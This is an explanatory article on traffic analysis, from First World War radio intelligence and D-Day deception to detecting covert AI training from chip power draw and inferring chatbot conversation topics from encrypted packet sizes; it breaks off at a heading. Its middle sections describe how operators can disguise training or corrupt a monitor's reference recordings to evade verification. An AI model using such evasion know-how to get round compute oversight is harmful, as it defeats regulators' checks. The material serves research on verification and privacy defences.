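# Traffic Analysis and Metadata Inference in AI: Monitoring Computing Power and Surveilling People

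## What traffic analysis is and why it works

Traffic analysis is inferring what someone is doing from the pattern of their communications (who contacts whom, when, how often and at what length) without reading the messages. Armies developed it in the early twentieth century, when radio let anyone with a receiver intercept an enemy's coded messages. Police now apply it to telephone records, and computer scientists study it as a threat to privacy on the internet.

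Two debates about AI draw on traffic analysis. One concerns how an outside party without access to a company's code could tell whether the company's chips are training an AI model. The other concerns surveillance, because machine learning can find patterns in encrypted traffic and link scattered records about whole populations. Both uses share two old weaknesses of the method. A careful opponent can fake the pattern, and a search for something rare turns up mostly false alarms.

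### The definition and its neighbours

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *traffic analysis* defines the term as gaining knowledge "by inference from observable characteristics of a data flow", even where encryption hides the information itself. It lists these characteristics as the identities and locations of the sender and recipient, and the presence, amount, frequency and duration of the flow. A similar definition in IT Law Wiki's *Traffic analysis* adds direction, timing and the size of packets, the small units in which a network carries data.

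All of these are metadata, meaning data about a communication rather than its content. Traffic analysis is the reasoning that an analyst applies to metadata. *The History of Traffic Analysis* (Borrmann, Kvetkas and colleagues, 2017), a brochure for the US National Security Agency (NSA), compares it to studying envelopes. In the excerpt that the history site Station HYPO reproduces, someone who sees only the addresses and postmarks on a person's mail notices a run of letters from doctors and insurers, and concludes that the person is seriously ill.

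Cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes and ciphers, recovers the contents of messages. In *Introduction to Traffic Analysis*, an NSA training text, Callimahos assigns solving and translating messages to cryptanalysis alone. In practice, traffic analysis and cryptanalysis help each other. Traffic analysts tell codebreakers who sent a message and whether it is worth attacking, and a broken message can confirm a guess about who sent it.

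Traffic analysis overlaps with the use of side channels, which are unintended physical or timing traces, such as heat, power draw or packet size, that reveal what a system is doing. Packet sizes on an encrypted link are both a side channel and a feature of the traffic. The address on a message is a feature of the traffic but not a side channel, because the sender put it there on purpose. A processor's heat is a side channel that involves no traffic.

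### How radio stations gave away an army

Callimahos explains that armies link their radio stations into nets, with the station of the senior headquarters in control, and that the lines of communication have to follow the lines of command because orders pass down the chain of command. A chart of which stations talk to each other is therefore a rough chart of how the army is organized. Analysts in the First World War worked out such charts from very little information.

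They began by locating transmitters. A direction finder shows the bearing from which a signal arrives, and the transmitter is where bearings from two or more places cross. The French had no direction finders at the start of the war. According to *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, a history in an NSA journal, their operators instead graded each German signal by ear, from very loud to very weak, and used the loudness to judge distance.

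Next, American clerks drew lines on a map between stations that exchanged messages, which showed the nets. As a rule of thumb, the French assumed that a station that always dealt with the same correspondents was a higher headquarters and that the correspondents were its subordinates. They assumed that a subordinate station sending "thick and fast" served cavalry, and that one sending little served a slow-moving infantry division or corps. Call signs, the short codes by which stations identify themselves, also helped, because the Germans gave cavalry divisions under the same corps call signs with the same first letter. At the outbreak of war, the French had identified four main German combat groups this way and placed them in Belgium (letter S), Luxembourg (G), the Woëvre (L) and Lorraine (D). Uncoded German messages later confirmed this.

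Changing the call signs did not undo this work, because stations kept their habits. They often continued the same sequence of message numbers. The German 183rd Division put the time and word count at the end of its messages, while everyone else put them at the beginning. Another station always opened by asking whether the receiving station could hear it.

The brochure's chapter on the war, also on Station HYPO, includes a description by an officer who likened the result to naturalists rebuilding a prehistoric animal from a few bones, with the radio lines as the skeleton of the army. By one estimate in the same chapter, traffic analysis located only 50 to 60 percent of the German divisions and groupings facing the British in 1917 and 1918.

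Once analysts knew the normal pattern of messages, they could infer intentions from changes in it. Several days before some of the German offensives of 1918, the number of messages in the cipher that army corps used for attack orders rose well above normal, so the Allies could forecast the approximate date of the attack without solving that day's cipher.

The clearest case is the American attack on the St. Mihiel salient, a German-held bulge in the front, in September 1918. *The St. Mihiel Offensive, September 1918* (Smoot, 2023) describes how prisoners' statements and aerial observation suggested that the Germans were pulling out. Aircraft circled a German position at 100 metres, saw nobody and drew no fire. Almost everyone around General Pershing, the American commander, urged him to call off the attack because they expected the planned artillery barrage to hit empty trenches. But radio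 bearings taken that afternoon showed every German station in its usual place and still transmitting. The Germans had never before kept stations running as late as one day before a withdrawal, so the analysts concluded that they were still there. Pershing went ahead with the barrage and found the Germans in the salient, though some units had begun preparing to leave. His intelligence chief, Dennis Nolan, likewise credits the radio evidence with largely deciding the matter, in a statement on DVIDS, the US military's media service.

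### Staging the pattern

The St. Mihiel inference depended on the premise that the Germans habitually switched off their radios before they left. An army that knew its enemy was reasoning this way could leave its radios on. The British had done nearly the same thing a month earlier, keeping up a pattern of messages that made the Australian and Canadian troops appear to be in Flanders while they moved in radio silence to Amiens, where they took part in a crushing attack.

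A simpler trick had worked at sea in 1916. When the German admiral Scheer sailed, he left his harbour call sign ashore and used another. British analysts knew this, but on the morning of the Battle of Jutland a senior officer asked them only what the harbour call sign meant and did not wait to hear about the switch. He then told the British commanders that the German flagship was still in port.

The most elaborate case came before the Normandy landings of June 1944. The Allies wanted Germany to expect the main invasion near Calais, so they invented the First United States Army Group, supposedly massing in south-east England under General Patton. According to English Heritage, the plan was also meant to make the real landing look like a diversion, so that German forces would stay near Calais. The invented army needed radio traffic to be believable. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*,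 dates the first false messages to 24 April 1944 and writes that a small team imitated the traffic of more than 150,000 men. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Quicksilver II* (2025), the Americans contributed 17 radio teams at 13 sites, which sent about 230 false messages a day. A British unit had trucks that could each transmit six signals at once, enough to pass for a division. To fake an amphibious exercise, its men studied a real one, wrote a script, recorded it and broadcast the recording. Ricklefs, in *Fortitude South*, adds that many of the operators recorded real exercises because they lacked the training to improvise convincing traffic.

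In May 1944, German intelligence estimated that there were 79 divisions in England, when there were 52. It is hard to say how much of this error came from radio, because the Allies also used dummy landing craft and double agents, whom Tavares ranks as the most reliable channel for the deception. In a parallel scheme, the Allies sent false radio traffic to suggest an invasion of Norway. Some German listening units missed it because they had moved to Finland to work against the Soviet Union, but Germany kept its troops in Norway anyway.

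Praun, the former head of German army signals, wrote after the war in *German Radio Intelligence* that his service recognised no radio deception before the landings. Yet he also claims that its count of Allied units left too few for a second invasion, and that Hitler's operations staff expected one anyway. If the false traffic had fully convinced the listeners, they should have counted plenty of units still waiting in England. Praun had a reputation to defend, so his second claim deserves some suspicion. The available evidence from 1944 is good proof that a small team can fake a traffic pattern without detection, but weaker proof that a fake pattern is persuasive without other sources to support it.

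Fake traffic is also harder to keep up when real work is going on. In 1918 the Germans sent bogus messages between their nets to confuse the Americans, who worked out the true structure by comparing message volumes during actual operations.

### Why it is cheap, and why encryption does not stop it

Danezis and Clayton (2007), in *Introducing Traffic Analysis*, concede that the method yields poorer information than reading the messages would, but it is still used because it is much cheaper. Every record of a call or message has the same few fields, so a computer can sort millions of them and map the network without the content. Listening to the content used to take a skilled person, often one who knew a foreign language. Software that transcribes and translates speech has reduced that part of the cost, but an eavesdropper still has to get past the encryption first. Agencies therefore often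 use traffic analysis for what Danezis and Clayton call "target selection", which means choosing whom to put under more expensive surveillance.

Encryption hides the contents of a message, but an observer can still see the address the network needs to deliver it, its length, and when it was sent. Danezis and Clayton give the example of SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers over an encrypted connection. In interactive use, SSH sends each keystroke as a separate packet, so an observer can count the letters of a password typed during the session. The gaps between keystrokes make the password much easier to guess, because some pairs of letters take longer to type than others.

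Hiding the pattern takes separate measures, and each has a drawback. Padding brings messages up to a standard size but adds meaningless bytes to transmit. Dummy traffic fills the gaps between real messages. In its strictest form, which military and diplomatic services have long used, a device sends a constant stream of encrypted data down a leased line whether or not anyone has anything to send. An observer then sees no rise in traffic before a crisis, but the owner must pay for expensive equipment and a full line around the clock.

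A server can hide which incoming message matches which outgoing one by collecting messages from many people, holding them and releasing them in a different order. The delay is tolerable for email but much less so for a conversation. Relay networks such as Tor, an anonymity network, pass traffic through several computers so that no single link shows both ends. They slow the connection, and they fail against someone who can watch both ends and match the packet counts. Danezis and Clayton regard this as a basic limit, because any system quick enough to be usable must deliver a message fairly soon after someone sends it, and an observer who watches for long enough will find the correlation.

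### Does a chip's power draw count as traffic?

NIST's definition of traffic analysis would cover analysing the pattern of data sent between chips over a network, but it does not cover measuring the electricity flowing into a chip. That electricity has an amount, a timing and a duration, but nobody is using it to send a message.

Practitioners have used the term more loosely. The NSA brochure extends the method to telemetry and to electronic emissions that are not communications. Danezis and Clayton include the German police's search for safe houses of the Baader-Meinhof group, a left-wing militant organisation. The police searched gas and electricity records for rented flats with spikes in fuel use and bills paid from banks in different parts of the country. Danezis and Clayton also describe a borderline case from computer security, in which the researcher Steven Murdoch sent varying amounts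 of traffic to a server hidden behind Tor. The extra work warmed the machine, which changed the speed of its clock, so he could identify the server by finding a machine whose clock changed speed in step with the traffic.

Writers on AI computing mostly avoid the older term "traffic analysis." They call the traces "side channels" and use "workload classification" to mean determining from measurements what kind of job a chip is running. Like traffic analysis, workload classification infers an activity from an outward pattern without seeing the content.

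The activities that matter most here are training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine its output. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error, work out how each parameter should change, pool those results across the whole group of chips and apply the update. A large run repeats this cycle for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer requests from users or other programs as they arrive. Training therefore tends to show a regular cycle across many chips at once, while inference follows demand. The two can overlap, because some kinds of training have the model attempt tasks, which is inference, and learn from the results.

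### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose an analyst has a test that flags suspicious patterns. Its recall, r, is the share of targets that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The base rate, b, is the share of all monitored cases that are targets. The analyst usually wants to know the precision, the share of flags that are right.

Among N cases there are bN targets, of which the test flags rbN. There are (1 − b)N innocent cases, of which it flags f(1 − b)N. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

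precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

If one case in 10,000 is a target, a test with 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate has a precision of about 1 percent. Among a million cases, the test flags 99 of the 100 targets and 9,999 of the 999,900 non-targets, so 99 of its 10,098 flags are correct.

When one case in ten is a target, the same test's precision rises to about 92 percent. When one in 10,000 is a target, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.01 percent for half the flags to be right. Raising recall from 99 to 100 percent would make almost no difference to precision.

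If a second test on the flagged cases has the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it would raise precision to about 50 percent and lose only one more target. But independence is a strong assumption. British police look for cannabis farms through unusually heavy electricity use, and can send a helicopter with an infra-red camera to find a house that is warmer than its neighbours. Both tests could wrongly flag a family with old electric heaters and a badly insulated roof.

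## Telling from outside whether AI chips are training a model

Rules for large training runs work only if someone can tell when one is happening. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations from October 2023 until the government rescinded it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed these rules in April and found that they relied on figures the companies reported themselves, and that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to check them.

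### Provider records, chip locations and the law

Many AI developers rent computing power from cloud providers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that these providers act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks keep records and check identities to stop money laundering. Providers already hold billing information and basic data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues argued that this was probably enough to tell what type of work a customer was running and how much computing power it used. This information would not show what data the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran.

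Ansari rates such records as usable now, but one provider's records do not show what a customer does with another provider or in its own data centre. A company that owns its chips would be keeping records on itself. The law also limits what a government can compel a provider to hand over.

Locating the chips is a separate problem. The time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

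US lawmakers are interested in the location of AI chips because of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. According to *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, location checks based on message delay are affordable and would give investigators leads, but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

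As of early December 2026, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK appears to require outside monitoring of what AI chips compute. The nearest US proposal, the Chip Security Act, is still a bill. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the government a year to require that exported chips carry some mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the Act among three chip-security bills that might go into the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for adding chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the Chip Security Act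 passes, it will address only where chips are, so it won't establish whether they are training a model.

### The rhythm of training

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) go through each training cycle together, and their power draw falls whenever they pause computing to exchange results. The rate at which the cycle repeats is called the iteration cadence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which the cadence is about one cycle per second, computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange.

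Inference on a busy server also runs in steps, but the server adds and removes users' requests at every step. Its power draw therefore fluctuates at many frequencies rather than one.

The training cycle is easiest to see across many chips at once. A single GPU has no other chips to exchange results with, and on one that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the cycle changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. Close to the chip, a better clue is the parameter update at the end of each step, which Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found to be the most recognisable sign of training in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. The update shows up as a brief, deep dip in power, and they expect it to be limited by the speed of memory rather than arithmetic.

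### Three places to measure

In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power draw. Studies published since then have begun to report error rates, based on measurements at three different points. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the point closest to the chip. Its data are telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself. The table gives results for operators who do not try to hide what their chips are doing.

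| Measuring point | Design | Result | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) | Nine readings, once a second; 1,404 runs on nine GPU types | 98.2% accuracy; 98.9% recall; 3.06% false alarms | The operator's hardware and software, unless the chips have tamper-resistant reporting |
| A probe on one GPU's power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) | About 10 million readings a second; 930 five-second traces | 97% accuracy on models that the classifier had not seen | Not the operator, but someone must install and guard a probe at each GPU |
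| A meter on the facility's power input (Kimpson and colleagues, October 2026) | 20 readings a second; simulated five-minute traces | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms | Not the operator, provided that the verifier owns and secures the meter |

The percentages do not rank the methods, because each study used its own mix of work and the last one used no real facility.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded power, temperature, memory use and six other readings, and gave them to a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees. When they left one GPU type out of the training data and tested on that type, accuracy on undisguised workloads stayed above 99 percent. They also ran a five-round contest between monitor and evader, with 20 families of disguise. The classifier averaged 95.2 percent accuracy on disguises missing from its training data, but it detected only 43 to 87 percent of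 disguised workloads when the evader had studied its inner workings. It detected all of them after training on examples of the disguise.

All of this assumes that operators report the readings truthfully, but an operator controls the reporting software and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them before they go to the verifier, and for a way to confirm that the monitoring software is genuine.

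Rarity is a problem even with honest readings. Suppose that one monitored chip in 1,000 is training covertly. The precision formula from the previous section gives

precision = (0.989 × 0.001) / (0.989 × 0.001 + 0.0306 × 0.999) ≈ 0.031

so about 3 percent of the flags would be right. Among a million chips, the classifier would flag 989 of the 1,000 that were training and about 30,600 that were not. A regulator could raise the threshold for a flag at the price of missing more training. Watching each chip for longer would help only if its false alarms were not all due to the same innocent job.

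Gargiulo and Kulp avoided having to trust the operator's software by clamping a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU. The coil senses the magnetic field of the current. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and used a classifier to detect training. The classifier performed almost as well with only one in every 256 readings, so a practical device could sample much more slowly than theirs. They also tried four ways of disguising training. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of training under three of them and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip during the parameter update raised the fourth result to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. All of these results come from one GPU and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well they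 apply to other hardware or to runs spread across thousands of chips.

### Following a cadence that drifts

A meter at the facility's input is the least intrusive of the three, but it measures only the total power draw of everything inside. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the training cadence in that total. Looking for a sharp peak at one frequency works poorly because a real cadence drifts. Each step finishes only when the slowest GPU does, so overheating or a congested network link changes the pace. In their simulations, a test of this kind detected 98 percent of runs with a constant cadence, but only 23 percent when the cadence wandered by about 0.4 cycles per second.

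They borrowed a better method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, compute how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
2. Compare each frequency with the median strength in the same frame, and take the logarithm of the ratio. The result is the contrast, which stays low when the whole load gets noisier.
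3. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the choices form a path through time. A path earns the contrast of every point it passes through and loses one point for each step up or down to a neighbouring frequency. Its score is the total divided by the number of frames. A standard procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the best path without trying them all.
4. Report training if the best score is higher than 99 percent of the scores from simulated facilities that run inference in place of the large training run.

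Training with a drifting cadence leaves a bright trail, and the path can bend to follow it. Inference leaves scattered bright spots, and the penalty for jumping between them lowers its score. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. The tracker found every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96 percent of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second.

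The meter has to be fast enough. Seeing an oscillation takes at least two readings per cycle, so a meter that reads once a second can show nothing faster than one cycle every two seconds. Most training cadences are faster than that. A cadence of 0.9 cycles per second would look like a slow swell of 0.1, below the range that the tracker searches. With such a meter, detection fell to 33 percent. It fell to 32 percent with a fast meter that averaged each reading over a full second, because the high and low halves of the cycle cancelled out. The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. (On-chip telemetry gets by with one reading a second because it also reports things like memory use.)

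Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways for the operator to disguise training, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still caught at least 95 percent of five-minute windows. The strongest disguise they found, a variant of one of the eight, hid 73 percent of windows. But a training run lasts days or months, and a test that combined a day's windows caught 87 percent of the runs disguised this way, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.1 percent per run. Combining windows is also necessary to avoid repeatedly flagging innocent operators, since a 1 percent false-alarm rate on each of the 288 windows in a day would mean about three false alarms daily at every facility. The disguise did not slow the chips down, but in a trial with a 30-million-parameter model the operator needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. Nobody has measured how much extra computing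 a leading model would need.

The main reason for caution is that the facility was simulated. Its training load follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference load themselves and have not compared it with a real one. Bulk inference jobs and servers that only read users' prompts may also repeat in regular cycles, as training does, and one GPU's power-management circuit produced an oscillation within the range the tracker searches. The tracker cannot distinguish these from training, so a verifier would first need to learn each building's ordinary rhythms.

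### Checking against declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a signature check that records the work the operator has declared and flags whatever departs from it, rather than learning what training looks like. The verifier can therefore build the check without examples of disguised training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. He used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random and counts the splits needed to separate a new measurement from the rest. Unusual measurements need fewer splits. He set the threshold using a second set of recordings of declared work, and an alarm started when three out of five consecutive windows crossed it. On the test day, the check detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm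 in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU would mean about 1,140 false alarms an hour across 10,000 GPUs. The true rate could be very different, because the GPU tested was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms while it was generating text, but a period that short is statistically compatible with up to about six an hour on each GPU. A verifier could act on fewer false alarms by responding only when many chips raise alarms together, as they should in a large training run, but Kimpson tested only one GPU and one model of 168 million parameters.

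An alarm from this check is also less specific than one from a classifier. It means that the GPU is running undeclared work, which may not be training. The alarm was on almost all the time when the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but proves nothing by itself.

The check depends on its reference recordings. If they leave out a kind of declared work entirely, any inspector would notice the failure. Without idle time in the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time. A corrupted reference can cause failures that go unnoticed. If the operator manages to train while the verifier is recording, the check may come to treat training as normal. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the threshold, detection of the hardest hidden run fell to zero, and nothing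 looked wrong from outside. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When idle time was in the threshold recordings but missing from the other reference recordings, the check missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

A monitor that raises no alarm may therefore be broken. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known training to see whether the alarm goes off. The known training must resemble training that someone might hide. With the 5 percent corruption, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training, so it would have passed a test that used only ordinary training.

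### How much computation, as opposed to what kind

These methods identify the kind of computation, but thresholds such as 10^26 operations are based on the amount. This matters if a facility is allowed to run small training jobs but not large ones, because the tracker would detect the rhythm of both. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much undeclared computation a trusted power meter could rule out.

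Every operation uses energy, so the energy a machine uses limits how many operations it can perform. But the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings, none of which the meter measures. The verifier therefore has to accept any total that the declared work could have used. If that work actually used less, the difference could have powered hidden work. Uncertainty about the energy the machine uses for everything besides these operations leaves some more room for hidden work.

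Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that declared work takes up. Let e_high and e_low be the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and e_hidden the lowest energy per hidden operation. Let u be the uncertainty about other energy use, expressed as the share of capacity it could pay for. Hidden work, as a share of declared capacity, is then at most

h × (e_high − e_low) / e_hidden + u

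Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. This gives a second limit of (1 − h) × s, where s is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. The bound on hidden work is the smaller of the two limits.

On an Nvidia A100 GPU, Kimpson and colleagues measured e_high at 2.19, e_low at 1.10 and e_hidden at 0.51 trillionths of a joule. Their other figures give u ≈ 0.26 and s = 2. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16, so the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. This can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. The figure is a cautious upper limit that perhaps no single run can reach. In a test, they hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity.

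The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware to measure its energy use. It falls to 0.071 if hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two parts of a real language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and to 0.059 if the verifier can also assume that the chip was never in a cold, idle state. But all three figures require knowing the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The verifier also needs separate proof that the declared work ran.

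Suppose a facility could perform 10^27 operations over some period, and the bound for one chip held for the whole building, which Kimpson and colleagues do not show. A verifier with the meter and a confirmed number format could not rule out a hidden run of more than 11 times the old US reporting threshold. Under the strictest conditions, the largest hidden run the verifier could not rule out would be 5.9 × 10^25 operations, a little over half the threshold.

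## What encrypted traffic reveals about the use of AI systems

An eavesdropper can use the same kind of reasoning on people who use AI models. A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and most services send the tokens as the model produces them so that users don't have to wait for the whole answer. TLS, the standard encryption for websites, preserves the length of each piece:

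size of encrypted message = size of original text + a constant

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network or at the user's internet provider can see the size of each packet and the time between packets.

### Turning lengths back into words

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used packet sizes to reconstruct parts of chatbots' replies. Some services sent each token separately, so subtracting a fixed overhead from the packet size gave the token's length. Others, including ChatGPT, sent the whole reply so far each time, so the token's length was the difference in size between one message and the next. The reply "I need more details about your rash." becomes the token lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1, counting the space before each word.

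Many sentences share the same sequence of token lengths. Two blanks, one for a four-letter noun and one for a five-letter noun, can be filled in nearly 800,000 ways. Weiss and colleagues narrowed the options by training language models to translate token lengths into English. They first split each reply into rough sentences by looking for tokens of length one, which are almost always punctuation marks. One model guessed the opening sentence, and another guessed each later sentence using the previous guess as context. The researchers trained both models on GPT-4's replies, which reuse many stock phrases.

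On 10,000 GPT-4 replies, the attack recovered the topic of the opening in 55 percent of cases and came very close to its wording in 29 percent. For whole replies, the figures were 38 and 5 percent. The test for recovering a topic was generous. It counted a sentence about alcohol and sleep patterns as a success when the original was about alcohol and liver function. The attack still reproduced some openings letter for letter from metadata alone.

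### Recognising a topic

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify the topic of a user's question without reconstructing any text. Their target topic was the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 phrasings of a question about it, then asked each of 28 models every phrasing 100 times. They also asked each model 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They added random spaces to all the questions so that stored answers would not distort the results.

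The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes, the time gaps or both: a set of decision trees, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, and a small pre-trained language model adapted to process sizes and times as if they were words. They tested the classifiers on 20 phrasings that were not in the training data. The score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50 percent. The last column is a projection for a case where one conversation in 10,000 is about the target.

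| Provider (number of models) | Best score | Tokens per packet | Projected precision at 10% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (2) | 99.9–100% | 1 | 100% |
| xAI (2) | 99.0–99.9% | 1 | 100% |
| Alibaba (2) | 99.0–99.1% | 4.4 | 100% |
| DeepSeek (2) | 98.3–99.4% | 1 | 100% |
| Groq and Lambda, hosting Meta's Llama (4) | 97.6–99.7% | 1 | 100% |
| OpenAI (4) | 97.1–98.9% | 1 | 100% |
| Microsoft Azure (6) | 76.9–99.9% | 1 | 0.1–100% |
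| Anthropic (1) | 91.2% | 6 | 2.3% |
| Google (3) | 81.9–84.0% | 18–56 | 0.2–4.0% |
| Amazon (2) | 71.2–77.5% | 1–2.2 | 0.1% |

Packet sizes revealed much more than timing. Against Mistral's large model, an attack using only sizes scored 100 percent, while one using only timing scored at most 64 percent. Google's models may have been harder to read because they sent many tokens per packet, but Alibaba's were almost fully exposed even though they sent more than four. Amazon's were the hardest to read although they sent only one or two, and it is unclear why.

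For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100 percent at 5 to 20 percent recall, meaning that an eavesdropper would miss most of the target conversations but would not flag any others by mistake. Microsoft's blog post on the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concludes that a government or internet provider could reliably identify people who ask a chatbot about sensitive subjects.

### How far to trust the 100 percent

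The projection applies the precision formula from the first section to the recall r and false-alarm rate f measured in the test, with 10,000 innocent conversations for every target:

precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

If the test produced no false alarms, f is zero and the precision is 100 percent at any ratio. But a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can easily get through a limited test without one. The chance of seeing none among n innocent conversations is (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5 percent when f is about 3/n. So even if the test had included all 11,716 innocent questions, a true rate of up to about 0.026 percent would be compatible with the result at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 10 percent recall, that rate gives

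precision = 0.1 / (0.1 + 10,000 × 0.000256) ≈ 0.04

so as few as 4 percent of the flags might be right.

The real test was probably smaller. McDonald and Bar Or do not state how many innocent conversations it included, but their results suggest about 2,343, a fifth of the total. For four models, the projected precision drops from 100 percent at 20 percent recall to 10.5 percent at 50 percent recall, and a single false alarm among 2,343 conversations would produce exactly 10.5 percent. With a sample of this size, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.13 percent, and the precision at 10 percent recall as low as 0.8 percent.

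These are the worst cases consistent with the data, and the true precision could be much higher. But to show that even half the flags would be right at 10 percent recall, researchers would need to test about 300,000 innocent conversations without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading the projections conservatively.

The test was also easier than real surveillance in one respect. Most of the 100 phrasings ask whether money laundering is illegal, so the replies probably resemble each other, and few random Quora questions concern anything similar. A real eavesdropper, however, could watch the same person over many conversations and collect more training data, which improved the attack in a larger experiment on one model.

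The attack looks much more dangerous when the eavesdropper already has a short list of people. For eight models, the test produced no false alarms even when it caught half of the conversations about the target topic. If one conversation in 100 were about that topic, at least about 80 percent of the flagged conversations would be about it for those models, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.13 percent. Whisper Leak is good evidence that an eavesdropper can recognise a known topic among a limited group, but it does not establish that anyone could pick out one conversation in 10,000.

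### What providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, all on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which benefited less from them than most models did:

- Random padding adds text of random length to each token. It lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent.
- Batching groups tokens into one packet. Groups of five lowered the score from 98.2 to 94.8 percent.
- Packet injection adds dummy traffic at random moments. It lowered the score from 98.1 to 93.3 percent, and typically doubles or triples the traffic.

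Even a score as high as 93 percent can come with low precision. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini on Azure scored 93.4 percent without padding, but its projected precision at 10 percent recall was only 2.3 percent. This makes Microsoft's conclusion, reached after checking its own fix, plausible: padding on Azure removes the practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or add that better attacks could change this.

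Cloudflare, which hosts AI models, adopted random padding after the 2024 attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never answered. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published independent test of how well the deployed padding works.

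Padding by the AI provider also may not protect people who use another company's chatbot. Many companies build chatbots on another firm's model. The company's server receives the reply from the AI provider and usually streams it to the user token by token, without padding, because common tools for building chatbots don't support it. An eavesdropper near the user sees only this unpadded traffic. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the web chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google both batch and pad their replies, but that a chatbot they built on GPT-4o with a popular web framework did neither. From its traffic, they picked the right topic out of ten in 92 percent of medical conversations and 89 percent of legal ones, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

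Zhang and colleagues also used language models to reconstruct whole conversations, and report recovering about 70 percent of the information on average. The medical prompts all asked which disease on a list best matched a set of symptoms, so open-ended conversation would probably be harder to recover.

### Identifying the model, the prompt and the task

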